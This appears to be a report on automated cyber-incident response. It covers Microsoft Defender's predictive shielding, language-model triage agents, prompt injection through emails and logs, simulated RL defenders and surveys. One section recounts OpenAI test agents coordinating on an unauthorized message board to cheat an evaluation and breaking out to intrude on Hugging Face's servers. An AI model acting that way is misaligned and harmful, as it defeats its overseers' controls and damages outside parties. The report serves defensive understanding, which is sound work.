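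The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The audit log records an invalidation of refresh tokens, which is what Microsoft says it carried out. Most likely Microsoft used the new MACE component to do this, and because MACE exists to deal with leaked credentials, Entra ID Protection treated each invalidation as a leak. The administrators would then have been right about which software acted, but wrong to think that it had misjudged their users' passwords. This is an inference, since Microsoft's statement doesn't mention MACE.

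Microsoft put the alarms between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, 20 April, but the audit log records the event within those hours on Saturday the 19th, so Microsoft may have written the wrong date. The log is the better evidence, at least for that account.

Invalidating a token is a mild precaution, since the user only has to sign in again. Here it led to a lockout because it set off an alarm, which raised the account's risk level, and the customer's own policy blocked accounts at that level. Each step worked as configured. Whoever wrote the policy had presumably expected Microsoft's alarms to reflect evidence of theft, and had no way to know that this batch came from routine cleanup.

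Affected users could recover by resetting their own passwords if their organization allowed it. A policy that required a new password instead of blocking the sign-in would have spared many of them a call to the help desk. Requiring a second sign of theft before blocking would have helped more. The administrator who found no strange sign-ins or other alarms had already checked for a second sign by hand, and the result correctly indicated that there had been no theft.

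## Restricting devices and accounts before they are compromised

Attack disruption cuts off accounts that an attacker seems to control. In November 2025 Microsoft added predictive shielding, which also restricts devices and accounts that show no sign of compromise but that the attacker seems likely to use next. Microsoft (2025) released it as a public preview, which customers could use before it was finished.

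### How Defender picks the next target

According to Microsoft's launch announcement, Defender begins predicting an attacker's next steps as soon as it has contained a compromised device or account. It overlays the attacker's activity on a map of the organization, called the exposure graph, which records how devices and accounts are connected, what each account may do and which machines have known weaknesses. It then identifies the "blast radius", the assets that the activity could affect, and models estimate the attacker's most likely paths, based partly on past attacks. Microsoft says this often narrows tens of thousands of possible paths to a few.

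Suppose a help-desk technician used her administrator account to install a printer on the accountant's laptop. Windows may still hold her credentials in memory, where an intruder who takes over the laptop can copy them. The map shows that her account can also access 400 other computers. If Defender detects a credential-theft tool on the laptop, it may therefore restrict her account before anyone has misused it.

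The same reasoning applies to devices. In an example from Microsoft's instructions for administrators, an attacker has reached one workstation, and commands running there suggest an attempt to steal credentials from a second. The second workstation has shown no unusual activity, so the only evidence that it is at risk comes from the first.

### The three restrictions

Predictive shielding can pause new group policies, block restarts into Safe Mode and refuse new sessions to exposed accounts.

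Group policies are settings that administrators write once for many Windows computers. They can include security settings, scripts and software packages, according to IT-Administrator's *Gruppenrichtlinien absichern*. A service on each computer downloads the relevant policies from a domain controller and applies them with full system rights. An intruder who controls the domain can therefore write one policy that makes every computer fetch and run ransomware. Defender counters this with GPO (group policy object) hardening, which temporarily stops computers from applying new policies.

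Safe Mode starts Windows with only its essential components so that people can repair a faulty computer. Attackers use it because much security software doesn't run there. Blocking it causes no problems on most days, but a technician may need it urgently. After a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed computers in July 2024, many of them had to be started in Safe Mode before anyone could delete the file.

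The third action is a milder form of the user containment in attack disruption. According to Microsoft's documentation, it blocks new sessions but doesn't end open ones. The technician can finish her work, but an intruder already signed in as her can also continue. The action is more disruptive for a service account, which a program uses to sign in to other machines, sometimes for every job it runs. Blocking new sessions can stop the program within minutes.

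User containment became generally available in 2026. The other two actions are still in preview.

### Five days at an educational institution

In March 2026, Microsoft described an attack on a large educational institution with more than 2,000 devices running Defender, including 11 domain controllers.

On day 1, the attacker was working from a computer without Defender and already controlled a domain administrator's account. Microsoft doesn't know how the attacker got it. The attacker explored Active Directory and tried to guess passwords, and Defender raised alarms.

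By day 2 the attacker had credentials for several more powerful accounts. Defender had detected signs of someone copying the database where domain controllers store every account's scrambled password. The attacker also created new local accounts on compromised machines as a way back in, then began moving through the network. Defender contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to sign in or gain access.

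Microsoft's description does not cover days 3 and 4. On day 5 the attacker resumed the attack using other privileged accounts and created a group policy that turned off Defender's real-time protection and its monitoring of suspicious behavior. This triggered an alert, and Defender paused new group policies on the devices it predicted the attacker could reach.

About ten minutes later, apparently unaware of the pause, the attacker placed three ransomware files in a folder that every computer in the domain can read. A second policy was meant to make computers copy the files and run them as a scheduled task, but none did. Meanwhile, the attacker sent ransomware directly to machines over SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, and encrypted some of them before Defender contained the accounts involved. In this second round, Defender restricted more than a dozen compromised accounts and other assets.

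The pause was partly a reaction to the tampering policy and partly a prediction that a ransomware policy would follow. The evidence against the tampering policy was good, because that policy had set off the alarm. The ransomware policy did not yet exist, so there was no evidence of it, and most of the paused devices had probably done nothing suspicious. But attackers often turn off security software just before they deploy ransomware, so the prediction was fairly safe.

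### What the percentages count

Microsoft reports the results against several different totals.

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 85% protected from the tampering policy | Apparently the devices within the attacker's reach |
| 700 devices hardened within about three hours | Devices that applied the pause, out of more than 2,000 |
| About 97% protected from encryption | In one place, attempts to encrypt; in another, devices the attacker tried to encrypt |
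| No devices encrypted through group policy | That route only |

Microsoft also writes that 700 devices "were saved from encryption", a 97% protection rate. If those 700 were 97% of the devices that the attacker targeted, about 22 others were encrypted. But the pause did not necessarily save every device that applied it. Some might have escaped the ransomware policy anyway, for example because they were switched off, and the pause did nothing against ransomware arriving over SMB. The zero in the last row is the clearest evidence that the pause worked, since the attacker tried to spread ransomware through the policy and failed.

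The tampering policy may have taken effect on the remaining 15% or so of devices. Microsoft doesn't say whether those devices lost their protection or were among the ones the attacker encrypted.

The account also doesn't mention legitimate policies. At an educational institution, a pause could delay the software for an exam room or a new security setting. It could also keep defenders from using a group policy to block file sharing between laptops or turn real-time protection back on. A device that received the tampering policy before the pause might be unable to receive the correction. Microsoft calls the pause temporary but doesn't say how long it lasted here. Few people would notice an afternoon without new policies, but a week could leave hundreds of computers without a needed change.

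### The ten minutes and the three days

Speed mattered on day 5. By default, a Windows computer checks for new group policies every 90 minutes plus a random delay of up to 30 minutes, so roughly 1% of computers check in any given minute. If an analyst had taken half an hour to approve the pause, more than a quarter of the computers would have picked up the tampering policy. Nearly a fifth, or about 130 of the 700 devices, would have picked up the ransomware policy, which came ten minutes later. An attacker can also make computers check sooner.

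The containment on day 2 gave people three days to look for the computer without Defender, reset administrators' passwords and delete the accounts that the attacker had created. Some of this work is slow. In its account of another attack, Microsoft notes that recovering a domain means replacing the key behind its sign-in tickets, removing malicious policies and checking permissions. Microsoft doesn't say how much of such work the institution's staff did, but software had to act within minutes on day 5 partly because the attacker still had working administrator accounts.

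It is also unclear why predictive shielding did not restrict those accounts on day 2. Defender had contained five accounts by then, which is when prediction is supposed to start, and it had detected signs that the attacker had copied the password database. Perhaps the attacker stole the credentials on a machine that Defender couldn't observe, or the institution didn't yet have predictive user containment. The theft may also have exposed too many accounts to restrict, since a copy of the whole database puts every account at risk and restricting them all would have closed the institution.

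### The case for acting early

Microsoft argues for prediction because administrators need the same tools that attackers abuse. A permanent block on new group policies would stop ransomware from spreading that way, but it would also stop administrators from managing their computers. Waiting until ransomware appears is too late, because many computers may already have fetched it. Blocking new policies temporarily during an attack, before ransomware appears, avoids both problems.

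Some permanent measures interfere less with normal work. IT-Administrator recommends giving few people the right to change policies, dividing responsibilities among administrators and checking permissions regularly. These measures make it harder for an intruder to gain control of group policies. They would have done little at the educational institution, because the attacker already controlled a domain administrator's account, and such an account can normally grant itself any rights it lacks.

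Microsoft's other case, an attack on a public-sector organization in June 2025, gives a stronger reason for restricting accounts early. The intruder got in through a flaw in a web server, stole credentials from the server's memory, and within 24 hours used a privileged account to copy the password database from a domain controller. According to Microsoft, this was the account's first malicious action, and afterward it was no longer feasible to stop the intruder from compromising the whole domain. Ordinary containment, which waits for an account to do something malicious, would have come too late.

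The intruder came back weeks later and switched to another stolen account each time Defender contained one. The intruder also got into at least 14 servers by trying likely passwords on many accounts. Partway through the attack, Microsoft activated predictive shielding for this customer, months before the public preview. Defender then also restricted accounts that had been active on the compromised machines, including a top-level administrator account that the intruder had not yet used. The intruder broke into three more servers in search of new credentials, and the attack tapered off on 28 July.

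Microsoft credits predictive shielding with the change, but a before-and-after comparison within one attack is weak evidence. Ordinary containment continued throughout, and the organization's staff were presumably responding too. Predictive shielding also did not restrict every important account, since the intruder still operated at one point as a Schema Admin, one of the most powerful roles in a Windows domain, after it was turned on.

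### When the attacker was never coming

Restricting a group of accounts can be worthwhile even if an intruder would never have used most of them. Suppose an intruder is suspected of stealing the credentials of 20 administrators, and would need only one, picked at random. If the theft is real, each account has a 5% chance of being picked. Restricting a single account would achieve almost nothing, because the intruder could use another. Restricting all 20 might cost $20,000 in delayed work and prevent $1 million of damage. By the formula for the action threshold, this is worthwhile if the chance that the theft is real exceeds about 2%.

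This calculation supports prediction, but if 20 stolen credentials justify 20 restrictions, a stolen password database seems to justify restricting everyone. That would lock out every administrator, as happened on Enriquez's test network. An attacker could try to cause the same lockout by running an easily detected credential-theft tool on a server where many administrators had signed in. A cap on restrictions or an exempt emergency account would also help here.

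Microsoft says it applies the same confidence principles to predictive shielding as to attack disruption, for which it claims 99% precision. But near certainty that an attack is under way provides little evidence about whether a particular account will be targeted next. Microsoft's descriptions of the feature don't give the share of restricted accounts and devices that attackers later tried to use, which would be a useful measure.

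Even an analyst investigating a single case may be unable to tell whether a prediction was right. If Defender wrongly contains a laptop for spreading malware, an analyst can examine the laptop and find none. If it restricts the technician's account and nothing happens, the restriction may have worked, or the intruder may have had no interest in her account. A blocked sign-in from the intruder's computer would largely confirm the prediction, but the analyst can't conclude anything from the lack of one. Microsoft could test its models on records of past attacks that nobody interrupted, to see how often attackers used the predicted accounts. That test wouldn't account for attackers who change their plans when they meet a restriction.

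The alarm behind each action lists the assets at risk, the malicious activity and the data that Defender used to calculate the risk. Analysts can undo the actions and search a log of what the hardening blocked, where an administrator could look for legitimate policies that were blocked. However, predictive and ordinary restrictions are both listed as "Attack Disruption" in the list of actions. Group policy and Safe Mode hardening occur only in predictive shielding, so their origin is clear, but user containment can be either predictive or ordinary. An analyst who sees that Defender contained the technician's account has to open the alarm to find out whether the account did something suspicious or was merely exposed.

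### Vulnerability shielding

Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), published on 17 November 2026, announced a preview of vulnerability shielding, which extends the idea to unpatched software. Organizations often test a patch before installing it, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Microsoft reports that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly patches remain open for more than five days. A shield leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to reach by restricting network connections, closing access paths or tightening permissions.

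Before an attack, an AI agent called the Risk Reduction Agent proposes a plan and simulates it against 90 days of the organization's real activity. The plan takes effect only if a person approves it, so this part is not automated response. During an attack, Defender applies shields on its own by default. The *Ignite 2026* summary says that the feature "autonomously protects exposed systems before and during active attacks", but the more detailed announcement and Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* both say that protections applied before an attack need approval.

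In the preview, the agent's plans cover only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server remotely. Microsoft says these make up 37% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploit. Clubic says this limit applies to the preventive part, and it isn't clear whether it also applies to the automatic part.

Suppose a database server has such a flaw, and twelve other servers normally connect to it. A shield could allow connections from those twelve and block all others. This would stop an intruder on the accountant's laptop from reaching the flaw, but not an intruder on one of the twelve servers, because Defender tries to preserve established traffic. The shield might also block an auditor's computer that connects once a year. A 90-day simulation would usually miss that yearly connection, though it should include a monthly job about three times. During an attack, Defender considers which machines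 normally connect, but it acts without anyone reviewing a simulation first.

The evidence for applying a shield is firmer than for restricting an exposed account, because anyone can check whether a server has the flaw. A shield also has a clearer end, because it comes off automatically once the patch is in place. An administrator can remove it earlier with one click, exempt particular devices and programs, or turn the feature off. But Microsoft also lets customers shield old software and programs they wrote themselves, which may never be patched. Those shields could stay in place for years unless someone removes them.

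## Language-model agents that investigate and choose a response

The Risk Reduction Agent, which proposes shields for vulnerable servers, is a language-model agent, a newer kind of security product. These agents choose their own steps and carry them out with software tools that, for example, search sign-in records or disable an account. Attack disruption also involves judgment, but its actions come from a short list. An agent with enough tools can combine steps in a sequence that nobody planned.

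### One suspicious login, handled two ways

Security teams have long automated investigations with playbooks, scripts whose steps a person writes in advance. Products that run playbooks are usually called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response).

Suppose someone tries a few common passwords on hundreds of a company's accounts, a technique called password spraying. That evening the accountant's account signs in from Lisbon, where she has never worked. A playbook for this alarm might have four steps:

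1. Look up the sender's address in a list of known malicious addresses.
2. Check whether the company has an office in that country.
3. If the address is on the list or the company has no office there, end the account's sessions and require a new password.
4. Open a ticket for an analyst.

The company has no office in Portugal, so the playbook ends her sessions whether an intruder has her password or she is at a conference. An administrator can predict this by reading the steps, and can test them before switching them on. But someone has to maintain the playbook, because if the company opens a Lisbon office and nobody updates the list, it will end the sessions of everyone who works there.

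An agent receives the same alarm but has a goal instead of a list of steps. It might search the sign-in records for the Lisbon address and find failed attempts on 40 other accounts that afternoon. It could then check whether any other attempt succeeded and discover that the intruder also got into a warehouse manager's account, which had raised no alarm. If the search had found only the accountant's sign-in, the agent might have looked in her calendar, found the conference and closed the alarm.

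The agent does better than the playbook in both versions of the story, but its behavior is harder to test. Each step depends on what the previous one returned, and a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. An administrator cannot review every possible investigation in advance but can limit the actions the agent may take after investigating. A company could also let the agent investigate and leave the response to a playbook.

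### Sorting alarms, recommending a response and carrying it out

Vendors call agents "autonomous" whether they sort alarms into real and false, recommend a response to the real ones, or carry out the response themselves. Only agents that carry out responses can disconnect a system, such as a hospital server.

Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* defines the field as agents that "detect, investigate, and respond to threats with minimal human intervention". The company's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent describes a more modest tool. It began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which Microsoft introduced in March 2025 to sort emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft has since extended it, in preview, to some cloud alerts and three account alerts, including one for an account compromised after password spraying.

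The agent would therefore handle the accountant's alarm. According to Microsoft, when an alarm appears, the agent assigns it to itself and examines the evidence. If the agent concludes that the alarm is false, it closes the alarm. If it concludes that the attack is real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst, with a written explanation and a diagram of its reasoning. The intruder would keep access to the accountant's mailbox until the analyst acted or another part of Defender disabled the account.

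The agent's recommended permissions match this role. For alarms about accounts, it needs to read security data and manage alarms, but not to disable users or isolate devices. However, a customer can run the agent under an existing user account, and it then inherits all of that account's access. Microsoft advises a dedicated account with the minimum permissions, since an administrator's account would give the agent far more access than it needs to sort alarms. If the account's authentication expires, the agent stops working and the alarms wait for analysts. These include alarms that built-in rules used to close, because setup turns off the rules that would close alarms before the agent could examine them.

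In November 2026 Microsoft announced Perception, a larger collection of agents. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026), four of its defensive agents are generally available. They sort alarms, investigate attacks, help write detection rules and supply information about threats. Playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but people must approve high-impact actions. Customers decide which actions need approval, so the product could act with much less human oversight at one company than at another.

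| Microsoft feature | What the software works out | What it does without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage Agent | Whether an alarm is real | Closes false alarms |
| Risk Reduction Agent | How to shield a vulnerable server | Nothing to the server |
| Perception playbooks | Whether an incident meets the customer's conditions | Lower-impact steps |
| Automatic attack disruption | Which devices and accounts the attacker controls | Cuts them off |

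According to Microsoft's documentation, its language-model agents have wide freedom to investigate but little freedom to act. Its feature with the most power to interrupt work, attack disruption, is older than any of these agents. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Google also sell security agents, but those agents' limits can't be inferred from Microsoft's. Microsoft's customers can build their own agents, which can do whatever their builders permit. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations* reports that customers had built more than 370 within months.

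In the same article, Vasu Jakkal, who runs Microsoft's security business, says that a human analyst remains in the loop and can trace and audit every action an agent takes. But an audit takes place after the agent has acted, so it doesn't require the agent to get approval first. If the agent wrongly closes an alarm, the intruder may have finished before an analyst reviews the decision.

### What a wrongly closed alarm costs

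If an agent wrongly closes an alarm, an attack may go unnoticed because no person reviews the alarm. This task can look safe to automate because closing an alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

An agent could sort the alarms from the detector that raised 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. If it sorted both kinds correctly 99% of the time, it would close 990 of the false alarms and leave analysts about 30 alarms to read instead of 1,020. It would also close one real alarm every five days. This would be a large improvement for a team that now ignores most of its alarms, but a team that reads them all would have to weigh the time saved against the missed attacks.

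Accuracy is a misleading measure of such an agent. Software that closed every alarm without reading it would be right 98% of the time here, since 1,000 of the 1,020 alarms are false. Microsoft reports measurable improvements in accuracy in controlled evaluations, but customers need to know what share of real attacks the agent wrongly dismisses. Rereading closed alarms would be a slow way to find out, because only about one in 5,000 would be a real attack. An analyst who reread a random 100 each week would find about one a year. Customers could measure the share much sooner by staging harmless test attacks and counting how many the agent dismisses.

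### Plausible plans that are wrong

Language models can hallucinate, meaning they state invented facts as fluently as true ones. Some invented steps in a response plan do little harm. For example, if a plan calls for restoring a server from last night's backup but the company only makes backups on Sundays, the command fails and someone notices.

An agent's wrong steps are dangerous when they can be carried out. An agent might find an unfamiliar account on the hospital server, conclude that the intruder created it, and disable it. If the account actually sends laboratory results to the wards, the command succeeds and the results stop. An agent might also erase an infected machine before anyone copies its memory, which can destroy the only record of how the intruder got in. Either step would sound reasonable to an analyst reading quickly with no other information about the server.

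Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu tried to reduce such errors in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025). They fine-tuned a small model, training it further on examples of the task. Their system retrieves relevant information for each incident, so that the model relies less on what it learned in training. It also uses lookahead planning, comparing possible actions by predicting what would follow from each.

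They prove that the method produces plans with a bounded probability of hallucination, and that more planning time can make this probability as small as desired, under certain assumptions. A simplified example shows how extra time can help. Suppose each action that the model suggests has a 20% chance of resting on an invention, and that the comparison always rejects such an action if a sound alternative is available. The plan then goes wrong only if every suggestion is bad:

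P(bad action) = 0.2ⁿ

With one suggestion this is 20%, with three it is 0.8%, and with five it is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes the errors are independent, and they often won't be. A model that mistakes the laboratory account for an intruder's may do so in all five suggestions, just as an inventory tool can cause two detectors to err at once. The comparison also relies on predictions, which can be wrong.

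In their experiments, the method ran on ordinary hardware and achieved recovery times that were, at best, 22% shorter than those of much larger frontier models. Recovery time doesn't measure some of the relevant harm. A plan that shut down and rebuilt every server at once might finish sooner than a careful one but interrupt far more work. The researchers present the method as help for security operators, who can reject a bad step.

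Ordinary software can catch some bad steps as well. Before running a command, it can check that the backup exists, that the account is not on a protected list and that nothing important has used the account in the past month. These checks don't depend on the model's reasoning, so the software blocks a command that fails them even if the model gives a convincing explanation for it.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

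An agent that sorts suspicious email has to read text that attackers wrote. According to Microsoft, its phishing agent analyzes the bodies of reported emails along with their files, links and screenshots. A language model receives both this evidence and its operator's instructions mostly as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection, which means including a passage meant for the agent rather than the employee, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the message.

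Logs can also expose an agent to prompt injection. A failed login records the username someone typed, and a web server records the web address a visitor requested, so outsiders can put text into both logs without breaking in. An attacker can trigger a response by forging sender addresses or deliberately failing to log in. With prompt injection, the attacker may also be able to influence the agent's reasoning about which target to choose.

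Limiting the agent's permissions is the most dependable defense because it works even when the model is fooled. An attacker could trick an agent that can only manage alarms into closing the alarm about the attacker's own email, but not into disabling the finance director's account. An agent that can also block addresses needs the same protected list, cap and expiry times as any other automated response.

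The designer can also separate reading from acting. One model, with no tools, reads the email and fills in a fixed form with the sender, the links and what the message asks for. Other software then uses the form to decide what to do. An attacker can still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but can't directly trigger a command. Marking outside text as untrusted and training models to disregard instructions in it also help, though neither is fully reliable.

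Evidence the attacker cannot write is also valuable. Microsoft's phishing agent opens suspicious files and links in a safe environment and observes what they do. If an attachment starts encrypting files, the agent should disregard any claim in the message that it is harmless.

Memory makes the problem last longer. Analysts can correct the phishing agent in plain language, and the agent turns the correction into a lesson for similar emails. A lesson that all messages from a certain supplier are legitimate would work well until an intruder took over the supplier's mailbox. Microsoft requires an authorized person to apply each lesson explicitly, checks it for conflicts with earlier ones and lets a security administrator reject it later. These controls apply to what analysts teach the agent, so an attacker could plant a lasting mistake only by persuading an analyst.

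### Defenders trained in simulated networks

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to choose responses. Hammar and Stadler used it to learn when to block an intruder. Much of this work uses the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of public competitions. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), each challenge provides scripted attackers, called Red agents, and entrants build a Blue agent to defend against them. Both run in an open-source simulator called CybORG. The first two challenges involved a small company network, and the third required several defenders to protect a network of drones.

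A Blue agent can become very good against the attacker it trained with and still do poorly against another. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by training specialized defenders and adding a controller that chooses among them. The combination could defend against several attackers over attacks of varying length and, to the researchers' surprise, outperformed every specialist. However, the controller can choose only among the specialists it has. The researchers left it to future work to ensure that such defenders generalize and to measure how well they do.

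A change of network raises a similar difficulty, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) examines how well learned defense policies generalize. For example, a defender might learn to restore machine number seven at the first sign of trouble because that machine ran the most important service in training. On another company's network, number seven might be the receptionist's laptop. A defender whose input has one slot for each machine may not even run on a network of a different size. Some researchers instead represent the network as a graph of machines and connections, so that the defender can learn from a machine's role rather than its number. They were still publishing work on this in 2026. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits the benchmark's fourth challenge, its reference defenders and the tables of results that researchers have built on them.

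A simulator also measures harm to legitimate work only if its designers include that harm in the score. If restoring a server carries almost no penalty, the defender will learn to restore servers on very weak evidence. On a real network, each unnecessary restoration would interrupt people's work. Simulated users have no real work to interrupt, so the designers have to guess how large the penalty should be.

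A useful test of a language-model agent would give it control of a realistic network with working services and simulated staff. The testers would mix attacks with legitimate but unusual events, such as an emergency repair at night, and record the attacks stopped and the minutes of service lost. Hammar and Stadler's replica network provided part of such a test for a defender with three fixed actions. Public results of this kind are hard to find for agents that choose their own steps, so the main argument for letting them act without human approval is the speed of the attacks they would face.

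### The break-in at Hugging Face

CrowdStrike's executives say that attacks run by AI agents leave no gap between first access and the intruder's next move. If they are right, any defense that waits for human approval will fail. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and both Hugging Face and the agents' owner published detailed accounts.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. According to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with the evaluation organization METR, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the test's solutions.

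| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm reveals scanning inside OpenAI's research network. On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After another alarm, OpenAI takes a compromised package server offline. Tests resume on 7 July. |
| 9 July | Agents gain control of an outside machine and use it as a base. |
| Saturday, 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
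| Sunday, 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers. |
| Monday, 13 July | Hugging Face's security team cuts off their network access. |
| 19–20 July | A third alarm leads OpenAI to its agents' role, and it stops the test. |

The agents worked fast. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, starting with the preparations outside its network, according to the company summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account of the same report by the Italian technology company noze, puts 7,677 of them on Saturday alone, or more than five a minute. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker, a small unit that processes datasets, to administrative access across several groups of servers in under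 13 hours.

Thirteen hours is enough time for even a slow analyst to approve a response, but the approval would have had to come on a Saturday, and Hugging Face doesn't seem to have had anyone watching the right alarms. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, 16 July, the company writes that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection probably came on Monday, the day the security team cut the agents off. Afterward the company changed its alerting so that a serious alarm pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

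Published accounts of the detection differ. Hugging Face's notice credits a language model that sorts the company's security alarms, and says that combining several signals revealed the break-in. According to noze, the later technical report acknowledges that several systems raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time because the alarms' severity stayed too low. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected only on Monday. In that case, AI helped find the intrusion, but only after the agents had been inside for most of a weekend.

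People then stopped the attack by cutting network access, replacing stolen credentials, rebuilding the affected machines and closing the flaws the agents had used to get in. None of the accounts describes an automated response ending the attack.

OpenAI had even more time. Its staff investigated an alarm two weeks before the break-in and traced it to the test, but allowed the test to continue. They acted firmly on the second alarm, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the attack ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had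 been. A faster approval process would not have corrected the decision of 27 June, but software that automatically paused any test whose agents scanned the internal network might have, though it would also have interrupted some legitimate research.

This attack shows that delay can make intruding agents much harder to remove, but it doesn't support the claim that AI agents leave no time for approval. The agents used more than a hundred disposable web addresses to receive data and commands, so blocking one would have achieved little. Once they had a key for signing credentials, they could create new credentials at any time. By Sunday, only a broad response could have removed the agents. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that language-model agents increase the number of routes an attacker can test and the speed at which failed routes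 "can be replaced".

Shutting down one worker might have prevented the whole intrusion on Saturday. The agents first got in through a worker that processes datasets, which Hugging Face can easily shut down and replace. Because a mistaken shutdown would only delay someone's dataset, software could act on very little evidence. It could have stopped any worker that began requesting the server's credentials from the cloud provider. Hugging Face has since chosen a simpler measure that works without detecting an attack, blocking workers from reaching the service that issues those credentials.

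The harm was also limited partly because of what the agents targeted. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and had not altered its public models or software. A ransomware group with the same access on Sunday morning could have encrypted a great deal before anyone arrived on Monday. To stop such an attack, the company would have needed either an automatic response or an analyst on duty with the authority to act.

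When Hugging Face staff submitted the attackers' commands to commercial language models to reconstruct the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they ran on the company's own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. An automated responder that depended on one of the commercial models might have stopped working in the middle of the attack for the same reason. The company now advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

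## What organizations, standards and laws let automated response do

When asked directly in surveys, most security teams say that AI may act during an attack only if a person approves. This is hard to check, because many companies own software that could act alone but don't let it, and some have software that acts alone without their analysts realizing it.

### How many organizations let software act

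Five surveys from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to what organizations let automated response do, and security companies ran or sponsored all of them. SANS, a training organization, published three, with sponsors including Rapid7, Horizon3.ai and Backslash: the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), the *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) and the *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations and employs Bromiley, published *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). The fifth is Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*.

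| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 444 | Using AI or machine-learning tools | 79% |
| Kohgadai | 250 | Running AI in their SOC | 40% |
| Lemon | About 300, judging by its regional counts | Having "fully" integrated automated response | 13% |
| Bromiley | 536, all using AI or planning to | AI that works with very little oversight | 7% of current users |
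| Darktrace | 1,540 | AI that can take some remediation actions independently | 14% |

The first two rows measure ownership and use, but even these figures depend heavily on wording. Of Crowley's respondents, 36% had made AI part of a defined workflow, and the rest of the 79% who used AI did so informally. Badlani and Bansal cite a much lower estimate from the research firm Gartner, that AI agents for security operations had reached 1% to 5% of their potential market in 2025.

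Darktrace came closest to asking whether AI acts without approval. In its survey, 70% of respondents chose "AI can take action with human approval", and 13% said that AI only makes recommendations. Since 67% said they used agentic AI, at least three quarters of those users don't let it act alone. Darktrace ran the survey online with AimPoint Group in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Most respondents held leadership roles, which matters because 18% of chief information security officers reported that AI acts independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organizations have deployed, but the two groups may also work at different kinds of companies.

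Because the question asked about "AI", it probably missed a good deal of automated response. A company can truthfully answer that AI needs approval while its antivirus software automatically quarantines files and its internet provider filters out floods of traffic, since few people think of either as AI. Other respondents may be mistaken about their own systems, like the analysts in Enriquez's paper who mistook Defender's restrictions for the work of an intruder. The 14% is therefore a fair estimate of how many respondents knowingly let AI act alone, but automated response must be far more common.

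Lemon asked, "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?" 13% of respondents answered "fully", 66% "partially" and 15% "not at all". The question doesn't mention approval, so a playbook that prepares an isolation order and waits for an analyst would count. Many respondents probably do wait for an analyst, because 51% said they typically take hours or days to scope or contain a confirmed threat, much longer than software needs. The "fully" share was 16% a year earlier. Lemon attributes the fall to caution about false positives and business disruption, but a three-point change in a sample this small could easily be chance.

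Bromiley's 7% is also hard to interpret. Respondents had to choose one of five descriptions of their AI deployment, and because "mission-critical" was a separate option, a company whose AI was both essential and autonomous could appear in either group. A deployment with very little oversight might also only sort alarms. In the same survey, 39% said they used AI for automated incident response, so the figure is again much larger when the question leaves out oversight.

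### How software gains authority

Badlani and Bansal describe how a careful team extends an agent's authority. The agent first runs in shadow mode, where it recommends a response to every alarm but takes no action. The team compares these recommendations with its own decisions. Once the agent's accuracy on one type of alarm passes a threshold the team set beforehand, the agent may act without human approval on that type only. Darktrace's human confirmation mode can serve the same purpose.

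The comparison is fair only if analysts decide before they see the agent's recommendation. An analyst who sees it first may simply agree, which would make the agent appear more accurate than it is.

A local trial takes a long time when an alarm is rare. Showing an error rate below 1% requires about 300 decisions without a mistake, which takes almost three years if the alarm occurs twice a week. The team can instead accept weaker evidence, keep approving responses by hand, or rely on the vendor's record with other customers. A vendor that turns a response on by default, as Microsoft did with user containment, chooses the third option for the customer. The response has then had far more testing than the customer could do alone, but that testing may not have included the customer's own unusual programs.

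Badlani and Bansal also warn that analysts lose skill as software takes over. If an agent handles 80% of the alarms and passes on only the hardest, analysts stop seeing ordinary cases and can no longer tell when the agent has begun to mishandle them. Badlani and Bansal recommend giving analysts a representative sample of the alarms the agent has already handled.

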